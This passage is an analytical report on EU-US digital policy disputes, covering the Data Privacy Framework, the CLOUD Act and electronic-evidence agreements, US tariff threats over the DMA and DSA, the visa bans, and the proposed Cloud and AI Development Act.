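Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August 2026 but had not filed it by mid-November. In 2024 Propp thought a noyb case could bring a decisive ruling within a year or two, which now looks too early. He called the framework's chances "mixed", which still seems right.

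If the framework ends, more than 3,700 participants will need another legal basis. Most would turn to standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. These are a less reliable legal basis than they sound, because the Court of Justice requires the same level of protection under them. Propp and Swire doubted in 2020 that the clauses would survive further litigation. The clauses have survived as a general tool, but Meta was relying on them when the Irish authority fined it in 2023. Propp also warned that a US administration might refuse to negotiate a fourth time. He noted that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 report had raised the possibility of sharing less intelligence with European governments if they interrupted commercial data flows.

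### The CLOUD Act and evidence for the police

US and EU law can clash directly over the powers of police and prosecutors, which differ from those of intelligence agencies. The CLOUD Act lets US investigators with a warrant obtain data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the servers are abroad. Congress passed it in March 2018, while Microsoft was before the Supreme Court contesting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The law made that case moot, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

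The CLOUD Act also deals with foreign requests for data held by American providers. US law normally forbids these providers to give the contents of messages to a foreign government. A British detective who wanted a suspect's emails from Google had to go through the US Justice Department and often waited many months, even if the suspect and the victim were both British. The Act allows agreements under which foreign investigators can ask the provider directly, if their country has strong enough protections for privacy and human rights.

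The UK signed the first of these agreements in 2019, and it took effect in 2022. Deedman and Propp (2025), in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*, called it a "game-changer". British authorities made 20,104 requests in the two years to October 2024, while the United States used the agreement much less. Fewer than 1 percent of the British requests sought evidence for use at trial. Nearly all relied on interception warrants, and British prosecutors can use intercepted material in court only in exceptional circumstances. The agreement has mostly helped police find suspects and prevent crimes, and is less proven as a way of gathering evidence.

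Deedman and Propp drew two lessons for the EU. The first is that the EU and the United States should agree in advance on which ground in data protection law allows companies to hand over data. Some British companies hesitated to answer US requests because they were unsure of that ground and because the agreement removes legal barriers without compelling anyone to reply. The second is that any EU member state that adopts a power to order companies to be able to supply decrypted data should have to notify the US government and Congress. Apple reportedly received such an order from Britain, which alarmed members of Congress from both parties, although the order was made under British law and not under the agreement.

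*Navigating Toward an EU-U.S. Agreement on Electronic Evidence* (Propp, 2023) explained why a deal with the EU would help. If a US court orders a provider to produce a German customer's emails from a server in Frankfurt, the provider may have to break one law to obey the other, because Article 48 of the GDPR recognises such orders only if an international agreement supports them. If a German prosecutor wants emails from California, the American ban creates the same problem in reverse. An agreement would lift the American ban and supply the legal basis that Article 48 requires.

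An agreement would not remove every conflict. Under its existing agreements with the UK and Australia, the United States can still use an ordinary warrant, and Propp did not expect the US or the EU to give up its unilateral powers entirely. He suggested limiting those powers by requiring investigators to try the agreement first, as a US–German treaty on legal assistance already does, or by ruling out unilateral demands for sensitive material such as government data. His 2024 claim that an agreement would "neutralize" European concerns about judicial sovereignty seems too strong unless the agreement includes such limits. For European governments that use American cloud services, a ban on unilateral demands for government data would probably be the most valuable limit.

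The talks began in 2019, stopped while the EU finished its own law on electronic evidence, and resumed in 2023. In October 2024 Propp urged negotiators to reach at least a political agreement by the end of the year. They did not, and the talks were still going on when he and Deedman wrote in June 2025.

An EU-wide deal is difficult partly because the CLOUD Act was written for agreements with single countries. The US government would have to vouch for the rule of law across the EU, including in Hungary, Propp's main example of backsliding. A fully reciprocal deal might also bar American investigators from seeking data about anyone in the EU, which would make it much less useful to them. Even after a deal, the US government might want a separate commitment from each member state. When it insisted on that for an earlier legal assistance treaty, the extra negotiations delayed the treaty by five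 years.

### The American turn against free data flows

While these disputes continued, the United States gave up much of its commitment to free data flows. It had promoted them since the Clinton administration and had written them into its 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. In late 2023 it withdrew its proposals at the World Trade Organization to protect data flows and to stop governments from demanding companies' source code. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, said that pressing for such rules while Congress was debating how to regulate technology would be "policy suicide".

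In *Transatlantic Digital Trade Protections*, Propp (2024) saw this as a partial victory for the EU's view that trade agreements should not significantly constrain privacy law. In one respect the US had gone further than the EU, which still wanted trade rules against forcing companies to store data locally. Propp cautioned that US policy might change again, and its position on regulating large technology companies did change. Burwell and Propp describe how, by 2025, the Trump administration was threatening tariffs over European digital rules.

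The restrictions based on national security have lasted longer. In February 2024 Biden ordered the Justice Department to control bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern". The department named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. In April, Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, which stops data brokers from supplying sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies they control. It covers any amount of data, whereas the Justice Department's final rule sets thresholds, such as health data on more than 10,000 Americans. The same legislative package included the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. (A footnote in Propp's May 2024 paper gives this title for the data broker law.)

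Propp predicted in October 2024 that neither party would abandon the new approach, and the Trump administration did let the Justice Department's rule take effect in April 2025.

In the May paper, Propp described the American system as a blacklist, which bans certain transfers to named adversaries, and the EU's adequacy decisions as a whitelist of countries with good protection. For other countries, the EU leaves companies to judge the protection themselves and use contractual safeguards. Propp found it striking that European regulators had spent a decade on American surveillance but had hardly looked at transfers to China. He suggested that the Trade and Technology Council could discuss the risks if it resumed after the US election. European regulators have since begun to act on their own. In May 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown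 that European users' data had equivalent protection when staff in China accessed it.

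## How has US pressure affected Europe's drive for digital sovereignty?

US pressure has probably made Europe try harder to depend less on American technology. Burwell and Propp argued in a January 2026 report that the Trump administration's hostility to the EU and its digital rules had sped up this long-running campaign. The evidence mostly supports them, but the attacks on digital rules seem to have mattered less than a fear that the US government could search or cut off services Europeans rely on.

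In their earlier reports, Burwell and Propp described a vaguer drive for digital sovereignty. In the title of their 2020 report, they asked whether the EU was building a "Fortress Europe" or preparing for a new world. Their 2022 report covered GAIA-X, a Franco-German plan to link European cloud providers, which has since produced mostly standards and labels. Looking back in 2026, they called the debate of those years a "rhetorical exercise" with few consequences for foreign firms. They thought Europeans had since moved from arguing about whether to restrict those firms to arguing about how much, and in which sectors.

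Europe's drive for digital sovereignty began before Trump's re-election. France had wanted to favour European providers for years, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked for a law on cloud computing and AI in September 2024. Support for France's position then grew. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark used to resist it on free-market grounds, but by 2026 most of the northern sceptics had come to support it, according to Propp. The Dutch government even blocked an American takeover of the company that operates the national ID system, citing the CLOUD Act.

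### Tariff threats

The pressure on EU digital rules began a month after Trump's inauguration. A White House memorandum of 21 February 2025 called for tariffs and other responses to foreign fines, taxes and regulations that discriminate against American companies. The accompanying fact sheet named the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The US and the EU reached a trade deal in July, and their joint statement of 21 August mentioned neither law. Four days later, Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital regulation.

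The French think tank Ifri (2026) describes a wider deregulation campaign that has also dismantled US rules on AI, cybersecurity and online content. If that is right, the Commission could not end the dispute just by treating American firms more gently.

US threats got the Commission to talk about the DMA but did not stop it from enforcing the law. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in its search engine and app store, more than the 2025 fines on Apple and Meta combined.

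A month before the Google fine, Propp observed that the administration had "not yet resorted to trade retaliation" on behalf of US technology companies. The threats have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported that Trump threatened in June to impose tariffs on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress asked on 21 July for an investigation of the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

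Trump promised such an investigation the day after the Google fine. In *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, Superville and Binkley (2026) report that he said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff. His social media post did not open a case, however. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) pointed out that Greer's office normally has to publish a notice, define the scope and invite comments. No formal notice seems to have followed, and no tariff so far appears to be based on the EU's digital rules.

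European exports do face new tariffs on other grounds. The day before Trump's post, the White House announced tariffs on more than 60 trading partners, including the EU, for doing too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. In November, Greer's office found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that harmed US commerce (USTR, 2026). In *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*, 冯 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the office had proposed a 15 percent tariff for the EU, the same as the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, and planned a hearing for 25 January 2027. The US government could still offer to lower these tariffs in return for softer digital rules, as Lutnick suggested for steel.

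### The dispute over online speech

On 23 December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from entering the United States. The best known is Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner and an architect of the DSA. The others are Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Rubio accused them of coercing American platforms into suppressing American opinions. French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans an attempt to undermine "European digital sovereignty".

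Propp (2026), in *The Trump Administration Targets Europe’s Content Moderation Laws*, judged that the bans were probably a response to the €120 million fine on X eighteen days earlier. The fine concerned the checkmarks, the advertising archive and X's limits on outside researchers' access to public data, and had little to do with censorship. Propp also noted that Rubio could have gone further. Rubio did not target serving officials, and the administration did not impose the asset freezes it had used against a Brazilian judge. Propp disclosed that he had once helped defend visa denials by the Reagan administration.

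The bans reflect a real legal disagreement. Under the DSA, national law mostly determines what content is illegal, and German criminal law prohibits Holocaust denial, incitement to hatred and some insults to politicians. The US Constitution protects much of this speech. Burwell and Propp give the American test as a "clear and present danger" of violence or other illegal conduct, but the Supreme Court adopted a stricter one in 1969. The government can now punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

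European rules can affect what Americans read because many platforms prefer a single set of terms worldwide. If a platform writes European restrictions into those terms, it may delete a post in Texas that no American law prohibits. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee (2025) relied mainly on this argument when they called the DSA a "censorship tool". They cited an August 2024 letter in which Breton warned Elon Musk that X's interview with Trump could have effects in the EU and lead to action under the DSA. They also cited a French police request that X remove an American account's post blaming French immigration policy for a terrorist attack.

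These examples are weaker than the general argument. Breton resigned soon after sending the letter, reportedly under pressure from von der Leyen, and the request about the terrorist attack came from a national police force, not the Commission. Propp rejects the description of the Commission as a "ministry of truth", because the Commission investigates whether platforms follow the required procedures. But he and Burwell concede that the DSA's "lack of definitions leaves a door open to abuse".

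That concession deserves more attention than they give it. The largest platforms must also assess legal content that could harm "civic discourse", a vague standard for imposing such large fines. A platform can protect itself by deleting too much, even without an order from Brussels. Propp cites some evidence that platforms did this under Germany's 2017 law on removing illegal posts, which was the model for the DSA's removal rules. Clearer definitions would reduce the risk, but the member states would have to agree on them, and Germany reportedly insisted on the reference to national law.

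Propp expected neither side to back down. In August 2025, he had already predicted in *Talking past each other* (Propp, 2025) that the administration and its supporters in Congress were "just getting started", and the visa bans four months later supported his prediction.

### The cloud dispute and the "kill switch"

The argument over cloud services is older than the second Trump administration. SecNumCloud, the French government's security label for cloud providers, is meant to make them immune to non-European law. It limits non-EU shareholders to 24 percent of a provider individually and 39 percent collectively. A service that uses American technology can still qualify if a European company controls it. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, obtained the label in December 2025 for a service that runs on Google's cloud software.

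France wanted similar rules in a planned EU certification scheme for cloud security. A leaked 2023 draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency would have required immunity from foreign law for the most sensitive government data, limited foreign ownership, and kept data and operations in the EU. Member states were divided. Some European companies, especially in finance, objected that American providers offered better security and products. The US government questioned whether the restrictions complied with world trade rules on public procurement. Belgium proposed a compromise in 2024 without the ownership limits, which dismayed the French, and the scheme was still unfinished in January 2026.

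In February 2025, the Trump administration began sanctioning officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Sanctioned Europeans lost access to Visa and Mastercard payments and to services such as Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com. Propp thinks this did much to convince Europeans that they could no longer rely with confidence on American cloud companies. They feared a "kill switch", a US order that would force those companies to stop serving Europe.

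No US government has ordered companies to shut down Europe's cloud services, which would be very different from cutting off a few people. In the closest case, the court's prosecutor reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account, but Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Still, the sanctions showed that American law could make companies drop customers in Europe. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to suspend its European cloud services, in court if necessary. But it might lose, and customers such as hospitals would need those services while the case was being decided.

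The administration's conduct elsewhere added to the worry. It briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in 2025, and Trump's ambition to acquire Greenland set the US against Denmark, an EU member. Scott (2026) observed in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* that the two sides were losing trust in each other even as their policies on AI and children's online safety moved closer. This fits the idea that Europeans are reacting more to American unreliability than to American views on regulation.

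### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). It would set four levels of assurance for cloud contracts, mainly those of public authorities responsible for defence, security, borders, policing and justice. Each level would add requirements to those of the level below. Member states would largely decide which level each contract needs, but the Commission could intervene. Propp set out the requirements for each level and the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would fall under it.

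| Level | Added requirement | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company hosts the data in the EU. If it is under foreign control, it guarantees that the foreign country does not require early reports of software flaws | About 70% |
| 2 | No foreign government can access the data or shut off the service | About 20% |
| 3 | No foreign country or company controls the provider | Under 10% |
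| 4 | No foreign control over components and products, and the highest European security certification | About 1% |

Suppose the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company wants a contract at each level. At Level 1, it meets the hosting rule because it is an EU company and can keep the data on servers in Dublin. It must also guarantee that US law does not require it to report software flaws to the government before anyone has exploited them. Propp warns that the US law on cyber incidents may conflict with this. That law mainly covers attacks that have already happened, so the conflict may be small. If the subsidiary cannot give the guarantee, it would not qualify for a contract at any level.

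At Level 2, the parent company has to obey demands for data under the CLOUD Act, and US sanctions law could force it to cut off a customer. Encryption might protect the data if only the customer held the keys, because the parent would have nothing readable to hand over, but the parent would still have to suspend the service if ordered to.

The subsidiary fails Levels 3 and 4 because an American company controls it. A European rival could also fail Level 4 if it depended on American components.

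Article 30, one of two exemptions, lets an authority choose a provider below the required level if it has no adequate or reasonable alternative. Propp thinks this could help American companies considerably. In 2023, France's data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the country's Health Data Hub, a store of residents' health data. But France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider, so the exemption may apply less often as European services improve.

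Article 18 would exempt providers from approved foreign countries from the Level 3 requirements. To be approved, a country must have an adequacy decision, must not force providers to give it access to protected non-personal data, and must not make them interrupt services. The United States meets the first condition as long as the Data Privacy Framework remains in force. The second looks difficult to meet because the CLOUD Act also covers non-personal data. An EU–US agreement on electronic evidence might help, but the Trump administration paused the talks without giving a reason. Propp expects that US sanctions law could also keep American companies from meeting the third condition, on interrupting services.

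European companies could also face foreign demands for data. The French provider OVHcloud acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data. The EU's own sanctions can interrupt services abroad too, as they did when Microsoft suspended service to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025.

Propp suspects that the conflicts with US law may prove less troublesome than they look, because two earlier attempts to block foreign laws achieved little. One was an EU statute against foreign sanctions, and the other was a ban on handing over non-personal data in response to one-sided foreign demands. The comparison is not very reassuring for American companies, because CADA would be much easier to enforce. The earlier laws required companies to defy a foreign government, which few wanted to do, while CADA would let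 a public authority give the contract to another supplier.

How much CADA would help European providers depends mostly on Level 2. OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15 percent of Europe's public procurement closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4 together cover less than 11 percent of contracts. If Level 2 also keeps American companies out, the protected share rises to about 30 percent. These comparisons are rough because a few large contracts can be worth more than many small ones.

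CADA is still a proposal, and technology associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked EU governments to revise it. American cloud companies have complained privately to the US Commerce Department, which has begun to raise the matter with European officials.

### Trusted vendors or European owners?

Burwell and Propp accept Europe's right to set sovereignty requirements, but want to confine them to functions where a failure would do serious harm across society or the economy. For these functions, they suggest a category of trusted vendors open to foreign companies. Their model is FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies at low, moderate or high security, depending on the sensitivity of the data. Foreign companies can qualify even for the highest level. Burwell and Propp would reserve ownership limits for rare cases, such as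 classified defence work, where the United States also requires foreign-owned contractors to set up a separate American company with American management.

Supporters of Eurostack want European companies to supply the whole chain of digital infrastructure, from cables and computing hardware to software. They argue that Europe's technology industry can catch up, given enough time and support. Not all of them want to exclude foreign companies. Burwell and Propp cite a March 2025 letter in which European companies asked for more help for European industry without restrictions on foreign access.

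Burwell and Propp have the better argument on cost and quality. European providers still have only a small share of Europe's cloud market, and GAIA-X did little to change that. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, concluded in 2024 that it was too late to build systematic challengers to the big American providers. A general preference for European-owned providers would make many public bodies pay more for worse service, and the protected companies might never learn to compete abroad.

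The risk of a kill switch makes a stronger case for European ownership than Burwell and Propp acknowledge. A certificate can show that a company encrypts data properly and vets its staff, but it cannot change which government has power over the parent company. FedRAMP is an imperfect model because the United States does not depend on foreign clouds the way Europe does. Burwell and Propp also suggest choosing partners by the criteria the EU developed for 5G networks, mainly with China in mind. One criterion is whether a foreign government can put pressure on the supplier, and American companies would struggle to meet it after the sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

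Ownership limits seem justified for the few services that a country could not safely lose for even a few days, but hard to justify for most others. CADA is closer to that standard than the dispute over it suggests, if the Commission's estimates are right and governments do not put ordinary contracts in the upper levels. Level 2 is harder to judge because, although it does not mention ownership, an American company may be unable to meet it however well it protects the data. It would also apply to twice as many contracts as the two levels above it.
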